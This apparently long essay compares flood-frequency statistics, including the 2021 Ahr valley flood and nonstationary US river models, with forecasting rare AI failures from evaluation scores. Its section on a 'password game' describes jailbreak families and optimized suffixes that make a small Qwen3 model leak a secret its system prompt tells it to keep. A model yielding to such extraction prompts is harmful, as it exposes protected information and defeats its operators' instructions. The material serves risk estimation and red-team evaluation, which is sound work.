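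In *Keeping Techniques, Methods and Models in Perspective*, Klemeš (1999) recalls a lecture in Prague at which a listener asked why he now criticized the statistics whose use in reservoir design he had pioneered. He replied that he had been doing engineering then and was lecturing on hydrology now. The audience laughed, but he meant it. One reading is that an engineer needs some agreed number to build to, which a fitted curve can supply, whereas a hydrologist who gives the size of the 10,000-year flood is making a claim about nature that nobody can check.

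In a reply, *Discussion of “Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions, I and II”* (2002), the British hydrologist Duncan Reed cites work on regional frequency analysis, including the *Flood Estimation Handbook* of Britain's Institute of Hydrology. Regional frequency analysis pools the records of many similar sites. Fifty gauges with 40 years each supply 2,000 station-years, which may include floods that no single gauge has recorded. Pooling helps with the shortage of data but only partly answers Klemeš, because neighboring gauges often record the same storm, so 2,000 station-years contain less information than 2,000 years, and because the analyst has to assume that the sites share a tail.

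Koutsoyiannis agrees with Klemeš that estimates of extremes remain highly uncertain, but still defends the probabilistic approach against its main alternative, the "probable maximum" storm. This is a supposed physical upper limit that engineers calculate from quantities such as the highest dew point in at least 50 years of data. A longer record would contain a higher dew point and so raise the calculated limit.

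The Venezuelan case partly supports Klemeš. The Gumbel fit was based on an established theorem but produced an absurd return period. However, the more general theory also allowed analysts to identify the assumption responsible and calculate how much the answer depended on it. Mathematics seems to have been more useful for exposing the uncertainty of rare-event estimates than for reducing it.

AI developers can answer Klemeš's objection better than hydrologists can, because they can check a forecast against a larger set of queries. But the objection applies equally to both fields when a forecast extends beyond the largest set a developer can feasibly score.

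### The noise term in AI forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the errors of the Gumbel-tail method come from. If the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the error in the highest elicitation score is

forecast − actual = T + C + a remainder

T is a noise term and C is a curvature term. Another term appears when the evaluation set happens to lack a dangerous kind of query that the deployment contains. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

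Both terms are proportional to the slope of the tail, so we measure them in steps. One step is the rise in score when queries become e (about 2.7) times rarer. On a straight tail, a forecast that is one step too high would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large.

The noise term exists even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the evaluation set and the deployment are both random draws. The noise has the same distribution for every model when measured in steps. That distribution depends only on how many scores are used to fit the line, the plotting positions (estimated rarities) assigned to them, and how many times larger the deployment is than the evaluation set.

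This noise is large. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum use the ten highest of 44 scores to forecast the highest of 891. The mean square of T is 10.4, so a typical error is about 3.2 steps. That is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25, even though the deployment is only 20 times as large as the evaluation set. About 15% of the mean square comes from luck in the deployment, which no forecast can remove. They also prove that no forecast from the same ten scores could cut the mean square by more than about half, provided the forecast shifts and scales with the scores, as any fitted line does.

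Testing more queries doesn't reduce this noise if the deployment grows in proportion, because the line is still fitted to ten scores. An evaluation set of 44,000 queries and a deployment of 891,000 would have nearly the same error in steps. A larger evaluation set helps mainly because a given deployment is then a smaller multiple of it.

The noise also raises the average forecast, mostly because of the plotting positions. The standard rule, i/(m + 1), gives exceedance probabilities that are correct on average. But the line uses their logarithms, which are not correct on average because taking a logarithm before averaging gives a different result from taking it afterward.

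With 1,000 queries, the rule treats the highest score as a one-in-1,001 event, but its average rarity on a log scale is about one in 1,780. The rule is much closer for the tenth-highest score, which it puts at one in 100 when the average is about one in 105. The ten scores therefore typically cover a 17-fold range of rarity, which the method treats as tenfold. As a result, the method overestimates how fast scores rise with rarity, and the error grows the further the line is extended.

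The direction of the fit adds to the bias. Jones and colleagues predict log rarity from the score, and unless the points lie exactly on a line, this makes the forecast score climb faster than predicting the score from log rarity would. The method also forecasts the score that one query in n exceeds, which is about 0.6 steps below the average maximum of n queries, and this partly offsets the bias. In the example with 44 and 891 queries, the plotting positions add 1.1 steps and the direction of the fit adds 0.5, so subtracting the 0.6 leaves a net bias of 1.0 steps.

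For a line through ten scores, the average bias on a straight tail is approximately

0.32 log R + 0.06

where R is the size of the deployment divided by the size of the evaluation set. At R = 100, the average forecast equals the expected worst case of a deployment 4.6 times as large. Going from 1,000 queries to ten billion makes R ten million, and by the same formula the average forecast would suit a deployment about 180 times as large. This probably explains much of the upward bias that Jones and colleagues found in their own tests.

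Other plotting positions can reduce the bias, but most of the scatter remains. Irving Gringorten's 1963 rule for Gumbel-distributed data leaves only a small bias, which can be of either sign. Schwarzer and Niekum derive positions that remove the bias completely, but in the same example these reduce the mean square only from 10.4 to 7.1.

### The curvature term

The curvature term, including its sign, depends on the model. The method fits a straight line to elicitation scores plotted against log rarity. If the scores rise more and more slowly as rarity increases, the tail is lighter than the method assumes, the line overshoots, and C is positive. If they rise faster and faster, the tail is heavier than assumed, the line falls short, and C is negative. The Gumbel analysis of Venezuelan rain made the second error by assuming too light a tail.

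As the evaluation set grows, the problem fades for some tails, such as the normal and lognormal, because they gradually become straighter relative to the noise further out. It persists at any sample size for truly heavy tails and for scores with a ceiling.

Fitting the line to more scores reduces the noise but makes any curvature matter more. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on two properties of chatbot replies in WildChat, their length and how improbable their words were to a small language model. For length, the average error followed the theoretical noise term fairly closely and changed sign when the line used about 80 scores, as predicted. For improbability, the average error rose from 1.1 steps with 10 scores to 6.7 steps with 500, probably because of curvature. The best number of scores therefore depends on the shape of the tail, which the developer doesn't know.

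### Errors on real prompts

The noise term raises the average forecast, so it probably doesn't explain why the forecasts from 44 toxic WildChat prompts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. Either the tail was heavier than the line, or the evaluation sets had missed dangerous prompts. (The reported errors are medians, which the upward bias affects less than it affects averages.)

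A larger evaluation set doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In one case, Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 evaluation prompts and made the forecast by extending a line through the top 50 scores. The riskiest of 2,050 deployment prompts had a 3.2% chance of producing an offensive first word, about 60 times the forecast. They picked this case to illustrate a large error, and it was the ninth-worst underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

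Correcting the forecasts afterward helped only moderately. Schwarzer and Niekum learned a correction from 33 sets of toxic prompts and applied it to seven others. Adding a constant to the forecasts reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0, and also rescaling them reduced it by a factor of 1.4 to 4.3. If the errors had been about the same size each time, either correction would have removed most of the error.

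The forecasts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum also used 5,000 WildChat conversations to forecast the maximum among 50,000 for five scores, and the average forecast was too high for four of them. The largest overestimate was 2.5 steps, for a toxicity rating, and the noise term explains only 0.8 of those steps. They suggest that such scores come close to a ceiling, so the real tail flattens while the line keeps rising.

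One of the five was the probability of an offensive first word under the smallest Qwen3 model, on a broader set of prompts. As the evaluation set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 to 25,000 prompts, with each deployment ten times the size of its evaluation set, the average error went from −2.5 steps to +0.4 and then +3.4. Part of the last figure may be an artifact, because the simulated deployment was larger than the pool of 121,097 prompts and had to contain repeats. But the error had already changed sign between the first two sizes, with the same model and behavior. A developer whose forecasts have erred on the safe side at one size can't assume they will at another.

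Rainfall tails have been found to be usually heavy, but there is no equivalent finding for AI yet, since even the WildChat scores bend in both directions.

### How much one query can matter

A small change in the data can have a large effect on the forecast. In the earlier example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.000001, one in 1,000 has at least 0.0001, and the line goes through those two points. The next table shows the effect of raising or lowering the one-in-1,000 value by a factor of about three. Its last column gives the deployment size at which the forecast worst-query risk reaches 0.5.

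| Probability at one in 1,000 | Forecast for 100,000 queries | Forecast for ten billion queries | Queries until the forecast reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 3.9 trillion |
| 0.0001 | 0.017 | 0.58 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.0003 | 0.061 | 0.82 | 42 million |

Raising the probability from 0.0001 to 0.0003 increases the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to 0.061, which is roughly in proportion. The deployment size in the last column is far more sensitive. The same change divides it by almost 60, and lowering the probability to 0.00003 multiplies it by about 1,600.

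A threefold error is also small compared with the variation due to chance. Nine times in ten, the riskiest of 1,000 random queries has a true rarity between one in 330 and one in 20,000. On the example's line, those rarities correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.000014 and 0.004, which differ by a factor of 300. The actual method fits ten points, so a single lucky or unlucky query has less influence than it does here, but the highest score still strongly affects the slope.

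Suppose the developer expects a billion queries and wants to know how many will produce the behavior at least half the time. The expected number is about 24 in the bottom row and 0.4 in the middle row. In the top row, the chance of even one such query is about one in 4,000. In each case, the riskiest query in the evaluation would have produced the behavior in no more than about three of 10,000 responses.

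## What if the evaluation set lacks the worst kind of query?

Chance and the shape of the tail cause errors even when the data contain every kind of event. If the worst kind is missing, the forecast is too low, the error can be far larger, and it can't be detected from how well the model fits the data. This happened in Germany's Ahr valley, where the official flood estimates came from gauge data that included none of the river's great floods.

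### What common events reveal about a rarer kind

Suppose that a share ε of all queries belongs to a rare kind. Let S₀(x) be the share of common queries that score above x, and S₁(x) the share of rare ones that do. The overall share is

S(x) = (1 − ε)S₀(x) + εS₁(x)

At ordinary scores the first term is much larger, so the common kind of query determines the curve. At high enough scores, S₀ falls below ε and the rare kind determines it instead. But a set of m queries shows the curve only down to about S = 1/m, so if ε is well below 1/m, the curve bends beyond the range of the data.

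In the earlier example, the line fitted to 1,000 queries forecast a worst-query risk of 0.065 for a million. Suppose the queries also include a rare kind, one in 100,000, that produces the behavior 90% of the time. The evaluation has a 99% chance of containing none of these, which would leave its scores and forecast unchanged. The deployment contains about ten, so its worst-query risk is 0.9, and it should produce about ten bad responses instead of 1.3.

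The evaluation would also give the same results if the rare kind of query were harmless, because its absence from the data limits how common it can be but provides no information about how dangerous it is.

The kinds of query that cause trouble are rare enough for the evaluation set to miss but common enough to appear in deployment. With 1,000 evaluation queries and ten billion deployment queries, these are kinds that make up between about one in 1,000 and one in ten billion queries. That range spans seven factors of ten, and making the evaluation set ten times larger removes only one of them.

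A mixed population is easier to handle when the record contains both kinds of event. At Pueblo, Colorado, *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) places the change from one cause of peak flows to another at about the 11-year flood. A 50-year record there should contain four or five floods from the rarer cause, which may be enough to notice the bend in the flood frequency curve. On the Ahr, the great floods come centuries apart, so a record of that length would probably contain none.

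### The Ahr flood of July 2021

The Ahr is an 86-kilometer river that drains about 900 square kilometers of low mountains into the Rhine. Its average flow at the town of Altenahr is 6.9 cubic meters per second (m³/s). Roggenkamp (2022), in *Das Ahr-Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, gives the official 100-year flood there, as of early July 2021, as 241 m³/s. That estimate seemed to agree with the highest flow the gauge had measured, 236 m³/s in June 2016, which the state environment agency classed as a 100-year flood.

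At 7:45 p.m. on July 14, 2021, the gauge recorded its last reading, 5.75 meters. The flood then destroyed it and rose to about 10 meters. In *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022) cite a peak flow of 1,000 to 1,200 m³/s, reconstructed from high-water marks. That is four to five times the official 100-year flood. They report 134 deaths in the Ahr valley.

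A flood of about the same size had killed 63 people in July 1804, and one about half as large had killed 52 in June 1910. Marks on a house in the village of Dernau show how high both floods reached. In *Reconstructing peak discharges of historic floods of the river Ahr, Germany*, Roggenkamp and Herget (2014) had used such marks to estimate the peaks of five old floods, seven years before the disaster. The official estimate still left out the 1804 and 1910 floods because continuous measurements began only in 1946 (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023, *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*).

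| Flood | Peak at Altenahr (m³/s) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 1804 | 1,090 (850–1,440) | Reconstruction |
| June 1888 | 280 (230–360) | Reconstruction |
| June 1910 | 500 (410–630) | Reconstruction |
| January 1918 | 240 (190–300) | Reconstruction |
| January 1920 | 170 (140–220) | Reconstruction |
| June 2016 | 236 | Gauge |
| July 2021 | 1,000–1,200 | Reconstruction |

The omission also affected the hazard map for extreme floods. The state calculated the Ahr's extreme flood by simply multiplying the 100-year flood by 1.26, which gives about 300 m³/s. The floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 all exceeded that. The map showed relatively little danger to built-up areas in the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 people who died in the 2021 flood had lived.

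Vorogushyn and colleagues calculated how much the old floods would have changed the statistics. They fitted a GEV distribution to the 74 annual peaks from 1946 to 2019. It matched the measured peaks very well, and its shape parameter ξ was 0.06, close to a Gumbel tail. They then added the five reconstructed floods and filled the unmeasured years by drawing at random from the smaller peaks, which gave a record of 228 to 260 years. They repeated this 10,000 times, varying the old peaks within their margins of error, and the median ξ was 0.26.

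| | Gauge data only | With historical floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s (269–365) |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s (465–795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | 8,663 years (2,645–58,731) |

The estimated size of the 100-year flood rose by only 39%, while the estimated return period of the 2021 flood fell by a factor of more than 10,000. The gauge-only curve was reasonably accurate for floods not much rarer than those in its record, but its fit to the measured peaks did not show where it became unreliable.

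Sediments extend the evidence much further back. According to Leipzig University's *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (2026), cores drilled from the floodplain contain deposits from floods in 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unknown flood near the end of the fifth century. That makes at least four floods in about 1,500 years, though their intensities are only loosely comparable, since the 1910 peak was probably less than half that of 1804.

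### A short record or a different kind of flood?

The short record explains the absurd figure of 100 million years. If great floods come about four times in 1,500 years, a 74-year gauge record has an 82% chance of containing none, so an analyst who relied on it alone would usually have made the same mistake. Adding five floods that others had already documented removed most of the error.

Even the revised return period looks too long. If floods like those of 1804 and 2021 really came once in 8,663 years, the chance of at least two in 218 years would be about one in 3,200. That calculation overstates the case against the estimate, because the period begins and ends with a great flood. Over the 1,500 years that the sediments cover, the chance of at least two is 1.3%, or 11% if the return period is at the short end of the interval.

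A different flood process may explain the remaining gap. Most of the Ahr's annual peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in June or July. Vorogushyn and colleagues suggest that a rare weather pattern, or an unusual way rain runs off the land, may produce the largest floods. The many smaller floods would then dominate the fit and pull the curve away from the extremes. This seems to have happened, since the peaks of 1804 and 1910 lie outside the curve's 90% interval. In that case, great floods would be much more likely than the curve implies.

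They present this as a possibility, but the valley may instead have had two unlucky centuries. The summer dates are evidence for a separate process. Leipzig University also links the documented great floods to summer, when the air carries more moisture. But a handful of floods is too few to settle the question. Fitting summer floods separately would need a longer record of them than the gauge had.

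Some of the damage was unrelated to the flow statistics. Roggenkamp points out that buildings now cover much of the valley floor, so a similar amount of water rose higher in the towns than in 1804.

### The occupancy term

Schwarzer and Niekum call the corresponding error in AI forecasts the occupancy term, G. Suppose the evaluation set contains no queries of the rare kind. Let B be the highest score among the common queries in deployment, and R the highest among the rare ones. The actual maximum is whichever is larger, but the forecast comes only from common queries and so estimates B. The full error is therefore

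forecast − actual = T + C − G + a remainder, where G = max(R − B, 0)

T and C, the noise and curvature terms, affect the estimate of B. G is never negative, so a kind of query missing from the evaluation set can only lower the forecast.

The effect of a rare kind of query on the forecast depends on mε, the average number of rare queries in an evaluation set of m queries. When mε is well below one, the set usually contains no rare queries. When it is around one, the ten highest scores may include no rare queries or several, and each one moves the line, so forecasts vary widely between evaluation sets. The highest scores usually all come from the rare kind only when mε is well above ten, and the line then describes the tail of that kind's scores. Reaching an average of ten takes about 3,100 queries if the rare kind makes up 0.32% of queries, and a billion if it makes up one in 100 million.

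### Two games with a rare kind

Schwarzer and Niekum built two settings in which the evaluation set usually lacks the worst kind of query. In one, the password game, Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt contains a secret word and an instruction never to reveal it, and every user prompt is an attempt to extract the word. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model's reply begins with that word.

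Each password has 1,870 prompts. All but six come from four families of moderately difficult jailbreaks. The other six (0.32%) end in 24 tokens that an algorithm optimized to make the model more likely to output the password. The optimized prompts raised the leak probability above 0.5 for 25 of the 40 passwords, whereas the mildest of the four families never raised it above 0.007.

The second setting is a gridworld, a simulated 8-by-8 grid on which an agent has ten moves to reach a goal. The agent gains one point for reaching the goal and loses one for entering a trap. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have traps on roughly three-quarters of their cells. The risk score is the agent's expected regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result on average.

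Each agent trained on only 192 layouts before the test, so about 74% of the agents should never have encountered a trap. A kind of task rare enough to be missing from an evaluation can also be missing from training, which is one reason to expect rare kinds to be among the worst.

The next table assumes independent draws. For the Ahr, it uses the rate of four great floods in 1,500 years.

| | Share of the rare kind | Chance the record misses it | Chance it appears later |
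|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | 0.32% of prompts | 87% (44 prompts) | 94% (891 prompts) |
| Gridworld | 0.15% of layouts | 86% (96 layouts) | 95% (1,920 layouts) |
| Ahr valley | 0.27% of years | 82% (74 years) | 23% (100 years) |

The actual password game is slightly harsher than the table shows. Each password's test prompts include exactly three optimized ones, so whenever the evaluation set contains none of them, the deployment set contains all three.

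Before any further training, the password forecasts had a mean squared error of 3.08 in base-10 log units, so they were typically off by a factor of 57. The riskiest deployment prompt typically had a leak probability of about 0.07. In a version of the gridworld that scored layouts by the agent's negative return (its points with the sign reversed), the mean squared error was 13.55, so forecasts were typically off by 3.7 points, almost the penalty for entering four traps. These errors include the effects of noise and curvature as well as occupancy.

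Better defenses against ordinary attacks may make the forecasts less accurate. In a harder version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum gave the models a stricter system prompt with examples of refusals, then optimized new attacks against it. The forecasts were off by four to six orders of magnitude on average, across four model sizes. In one extreme split, chosen as an illustration, three deployment prompts had leak probabilities above 0.1, the highest being 0.38, while the forecast was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The comparison with the original game is imperfect because they also removed one family of ordinary prompts.

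Failures are easier to forecast when a model fails often. In the original game, the larger Qwen3-8B had leak probabilities above 0.1 on about 3% to 4% of deployment prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts would contain one or two such prompts on average. Forecasts for this model were typically off by a factor of 12.

Both games show how much damage a missing kind of query can do, but not how often real traffic contains one, because their designers chose each kind's share of the queries. Schwarzer and Niekum saw no clear sign of a missing kind in their WildChat tests with 5,000 evaluation prompts. Nobody has run such tests at close to deployment scale, where much rarer kinds would appear.

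### Why a better curve doesn't help

Suppose two models respond identically to ordinary prompts, but one almost never yields to an optimized attack and the other almost always does. If the evaluation contains no optimized attacks, both models get the same scores. Any method that uses only those scores must give both the same forecast, and that forecast will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

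This argument applies to every choice of curve. Fitting the line to more scores can reduce noise, and a generalized Pareto distribution (the threshold formula with ξ left free) can follow a heavier tail, but neither adds information about queries missing from the evaluation. A heavier curve might happen to reach the right level for the vulnerable model, but it would be far too high for the other model. A developer can add a safety margin but can't use the evaluation scores to choose its size.

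Calibration improved the forecasts in the password game, but it needed results from full-size deployments that included the optimized prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used such results for 33 passwords to learn the same kind of correction they had made on the toxic prompts, then applied it to seven other passwords. The squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.74, which means forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 7 instead of 57. Calibration corrects the average gap, and it can't distinguish a password with a working attack from one without when their ordinary scores look alike.

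### Evidence from outside the evaluation set

The Ahr's sediments are useful because they overrepresent large floods. Leipzig University reports that small and medium floods leave no detectable deposits in the floodplain, so the cores contain mainly the floods that the gauge was likely to miss. AI developers can likewise look for sources that overrepresent dangerous queries, such as published jailbreaks, incident reports from earlier models, and deliberate searches for attacks.

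The harder password game shows how useful a successful search can be. For three of the four model sizes, the optimized attacks worked so reliably that a constant forecast of 1, which ignores the evaluation scores, was typically off by a factor of only 1.2 to 6. The fitted lines were off by at least four orders of magnitude on average. For the remaining size, 1.7 billion parameters, the first round of attacks broke no passwords and the researchers did not run another. The constant forecast for that size was too high by about 14 orders of magnitude.

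A search can show that a dangerous kind of query exists and how dangerous it is, but not how common it is. That is often enough to forecast worst-query risk. In a deployment of ten billion independent queries, a kind that makes up one in three billion still has a 96% chance of appearing. Unless a developer has good reason to think that users won't send anything like the worst known prompt, the forecast should be at least as high as that prompt's elicitation probability. Forecasts of aggregate risk and behavior frequency also require an estimate of ε. For river floods, flood marks and dated sediments provide such an estimate, but finding an attack in a laboratory doesn't show how often users would send it.

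Old evidence may also come from a system that has since changed. Vorogushyn and colleagues warn that their method assumes stationarity, which may not hold if the historical floods happened in a different climate. Similarly, a developer can't be sure that a jailbreak found on an earlier model works on a new one until they rerun it.

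## Does modeling change improve forecasts of floods?

An analyst who suspects that a river has changed can fit a nonstationary model, which lets the flood distribution change over time. In the largest test on US rivers, such models improved forecasts mainly where people had physically altered the catchment, and then only when used to estimate current conditions. Extending a fitted trend into the future rarely helped.

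### How a nonstationary model works

Most flood distributions have a location (the typical size of a flood), a scale (how much floods vary) and a shape (the type of tail). A stationary model holds all three constant. *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* (Faulkner and Warren, 2020) explains to English flood engineers how to let the location, the scale or both change. The guidance holds the shape constant because estimates of it are too uncertain, so the extra modeling doesn't improve the estimate of the parameter that matters most for the rarest floods.

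The location and scale can be modeled as depending on time or on a cause such as rainfall or urbanization. Time is only a proxy for whatever is physically changing the floods, so modeling a cause is better in principle. But Faulkner and Warren warn that anything with a trend, such as mobile phone ownership, can correlate with growing floods.

USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) uses one of the simplest versions, a straight line fitted to the logs of the annual peaks:

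ln Q = β₀ + β₁x + ε

Q is the year's peak flow, x is the year or the cause, and ε is random variation with standard deviation σ. To estimate the 100-year flood under particular conditions, the analyst puts in the matching value of x:

Q₁₀₀ = exp(β₀ + β₁x + Kσ)

K is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the 100-year flood. It is about 2.3 if the logs follow a normal distribution, and it changes with their skew. (When conditions change, "100-year flood" can only mean the flood with a 1% chance in a given year.)

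The adjustment roughly doubled the estimated 100-year flood for the Wild Rice River in North Dakota. A typical annual peak was 82 cubic feet per second up to 1992 and 468 afterward. Annual precipitation had also jumped, the soil held more water, and peaks that had come mainly in spring began to come in summer too. USGS set x to 0 for the years up to 1992 and to 1 for later years, which gave β₀ = 4.40 and β₁ = 1.74. The fitted model put the 100-year flood under 2020 conditions at 5,321 cubic feet per second, compared with 2,586 for a stationary model fitted to the whole record.

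The stationary model treats the jump as ordinary variation, so its mean is too low for current conditions and its spread is too wide, with a σ of 1.65 compared with 1.40 in the adjusted model. The low mean reduces the estimate and the wide spread raises it. These errors only partly cancel, and the estimate is still less than half of the adjusted figure.

Adjusting for a cause that varies from year to year, such as rainfall, takes an extra step because nobody knows next year's value. USGS calculates the chance of a flood for each possible amount of rain, then averages these chances, weighting each by how likely that amount is. On the Roseau River in Minnesota, the stationary estimate of the 100-year flood, which assumes flood risk doesn't change, is 6,486 cubic feet per second. Adjusting for time raises it to 8,463, and adjusting for precipitation raises it to 7,993.

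The time and climate adjustments agreed to within 25% in about three-quarters of the cases where USGS could use both. This is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be, because both adjustments use the same flow record. The climate adjustment also depends on time, since USGS estimated the 2020 climate by fitting a trend or step to past climate data.

### Why the error of a trend grows

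If x is the year, extending the trend only requires putting a future year into the formula. The standard error of the predicted mean in year t is

σ√(1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of years in the record, the tᵢ are those years, and t̄ is their midpoint. The term 1/n comes from uncertainty about the average level of the floods. The other term comes from uncertainty about the slope. It grows with distance from the midpoint because even a small error in the slope moves the far end of the line a long way.

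The next table applies this formula to a 50-year record with σ = 0.7, about the value for the Roseau River. The last column gives the factor by which the typical flood could plausibly be higher or lower than the estimate.

| Estimate of the typical flood | Standard error (log scale) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary model | 0.10 | 1.2× |
| Trend, last year of the record | 0.20 | 1.5× |
| Trend, 25 years later | 0.35 | 2.0× |
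| Trend, 50 years later | 0.52 | 2.8× |

These margins are too narrow in practice. They are calculated as if the true trend were a straight line, and they leave out uncertainty about σ and K, which matters more for rare floods.

A stationary model has less random error than a trend model, but it is biased if there is a real trend. The bias equals the true slope times the distance from the midpoint of the record. A trend model adds random error equal to the standard error of the estimated slope times the same distance. The distance therefore cancels out, and the trend model has the smaller mean squared error only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. In the 50-year example, this means the typical flood would have to grow by more than about 41% over the record.

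A compromise is to fit the trend up to the last year of the record and assume no further change after that. Hydrologists call this an updated stationary model. For a forecast 25 years past the end of the same record, it does better than the ordinary stationary model if the true growth in the typical flood over the 50 years was more than about 22%, and better than the extended trend unless that growth was more than about 80%. Stopping the trend can be the best choice even if the real trend continues, because the slope is so uncertain.

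### The dispute over stationarity

Hydrologists have disagreed about when a changing environment justifies a model that changes over time. Milly and colleagues declared stationarity dead in 2008 because of climate change. Engineers had long known how to allow for other changes, such as dams and paving.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity is "immortal". They argued that a nonstationary model requires more than evidence of change, because the analyst must specify how flood probabilities depend on time. If the mean varies at random with standard deviation σ_Z, and floods vary around it with standard deviation σ_X, the combined process is still stationary, with a larger standard deviation of √(σ_X² + σ_Z²).

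They also described the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A correct nonstationary model reduces bias, but its extra parameters increase the variance of the estimate. If the model relies on poor projections, it can increase both. They accepted nonstationary models where there is good information about the cause of the change, such as a record of how a city has grown.

Their example with a random mean leaves out a case that matters to engineers, in which the mean moves to a new level at random and then stays there for decades. The process may be stationary over many centuries, but a bridge with a 50-year life will mostly face the current level, so the long-run average could be a poor guide. An analyst would then want to update the estimate without claiming to know where the mean will go next.

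Other critics stressed that chance variation can easily look like change. In a 2012 comment, the hydrologist N. C. Matalas pointed to the long memory of some natural processes. Serinaldi and Kilsby's *Stationarity is undead* (2015) is subtitled "Uncertainty dominates the distribution of extremes". USGS cites them, among others, in advising analysts to look for a physical cause before fitting a nonstationary model.

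Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, accepted much of this. They describe a flow record as

Z = a(t) + b(t)z

where a and b change over time in a definite way and z is random but stationary. A nonstationary model therefore keeps a stationary part, as Montanari and Koutsoyiannis had insisted. They also agreed that extra parameters add uncertainty, and cited Serinaldi and Kilsby on how hard it would be to identify the effects of climate change from observations alone. They wanted to combine flow data with climate theory, models and expert opinion.

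They objected mainly to treating the failure to detect a trend as evidence that none exists. A real trend can grow for decades before it is detectable in noisy data. The 50-year example supports them, since a standard test at the 5% level would detect a 25% rise in the typical flood only about 10% of the time and a doubling about half the time.

They also found it inconsistent for some critics to suggest keeping a stationary model but widening its uncertainty to allow for climate change. If the spread is wider in the future than in the past, the distribution has changed over time, so the model is nonstationary by definition.

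So part of the dispute is about words. The rest is about what to do when physics implies that floods will change but nobody can say by how much. Milly and colleagues would use climate projections and try to account for their errors, while Montanari and Koutsoyiannis think a stationary model may do better if the projections are highly uncertain. Neither side recommended simply extending a line through past floods. Milly and colleagues had called for a successor to stationarity but conceded that they had not found one.

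### Predicting the second half of a record

Testing forecasts on data that the analyst has not used can partly settle the dispute. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues did this in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (2017), using 1,250 US records of annual peak flows. They fitted models to the first half of each record and checked the predictions against the second half. All the models used the US standard, the log-Pearson type III distribution, in which the logarithms of the flows follow a skewed bell curve.

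| Model | What it assumes about the second half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Floods follow the same distribution as in the first half | Preferred overall |
| Extended trend | The first half's trend continues | Rarely preferred |
| Updated stationary | Conditions stay as they were at the end of the first half | Strongly preferred where physical changes had affected first-half floods |

Earlier studies had shown that nonstationary models can describe past floods better. That is much easier than forecasting, because a model with more parameters can fit accidental patterns in the data. A run of large floods near the end of the first half of the record will tilt a fitted trend upward even if nothing has changed. The stationary model has no trend, and the updated model applies the trend only up to the end of the first half. The model that extends the trend keeps applying it through the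 rest of the record, so the error from the accidental tilt keeps growing.

A physical alteration gives the analyst a reason to believe that the old data are out of date. It usually gives much less reason to expect further change at the same rate. A new suburb sends more water into the river for as long as it stands, but building may stop when the land runs out. The analyst then knows that conditions have changed without knowing how to extrapolate the change, and the updated model uses only what the analyst knows. (An AI developer who has just retrained a model is in a similar position.)

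Houston's Brays Bayou is one such catchment. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis for Urban Watersheds* describes it as an urbanized stream whose average flood rose abruptly around 1968. A straight line fitted to data from both sides of the jump would show a gradual rise instead, and extending that line would predict further growth that the jump gives no evidence for.

Luke and colleagues' test is a limited guide to the rarest floods. Half of a river's record rarely contains a flood whose return period is much longer than that half, so the results mostly reflect more ordinary floods. The 1,250 rivers also provide fewer than 1,250 independent tests, because neighboring rivers share wet and dry decades. And the test can't show what will happen if climate change accelerates. A trend that was too weak to improve past forecasts could become strong enough to matter, a possibility that worried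 Milly and colleagues.

### Gradual trend or sudden step?

Even estimating current conditions requires deciding what kind of change took place. The annual peaks on the South Branch Two Rivers in Minnesota have both a statistically significant trend and a significant change point, or sudden step, in 1961. USGS fitted each separately and estimated the 100-year flood in 2020 at 5,287 cubic feet per second with the step model and 9,462 with the trend model.

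The record ends in 2020, so this difference of almost 80% involves no extrapolation in time. After 2020 the gap would widen every year, because the trend model's estimate keeps rising while the step model's stays constant.

This ambiguity is common. Of the 153 gauges USGS studied in nine states whose peaks had changed significantly, 107 had both a trend and a change point. USGS modeled the changes at those 107 as steps, following the usual advice to look for a change point first and then test for trends on each side of it, but it notes that a closer look at individual rivers might support a different choice.

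Ignoring the change would also have led to large errors. Adjusting for time changed the estimated 100-year flood by −80% to +100%. Floods have become smaller on some rivers, such as the Powder River in Montana, where the adjustment reduced the estimate from 39,608 to 23,310 cubic feet per second. An engineer using the higher figure there might build something much larger than necessary.

Even at gauges selected because their floods had changed, time explained on average only 13% of the variation in the log peaks, while climate variables explained 34%. The rest was mostly ordinary year-to-year variation, which makes the slopes hard to estimate. The typical 95% interval for the 100-year flood ran from 28% below the estimate to 38% above it for the stationary method, and from 32% below to 43% above for the time-adjusted one. At some gauges the upper limit was more than 400% above the adjusted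 estimate, particularly where the record was shorter than 70 years or contained several large outliers.

These intervals also don't include uncertainty about whether to model the change as a step or a trend, because USGS calculated each one for a model it had already chosen. At the South Branch Two Rivers, that choice matters more than one would expect from the typical interval.

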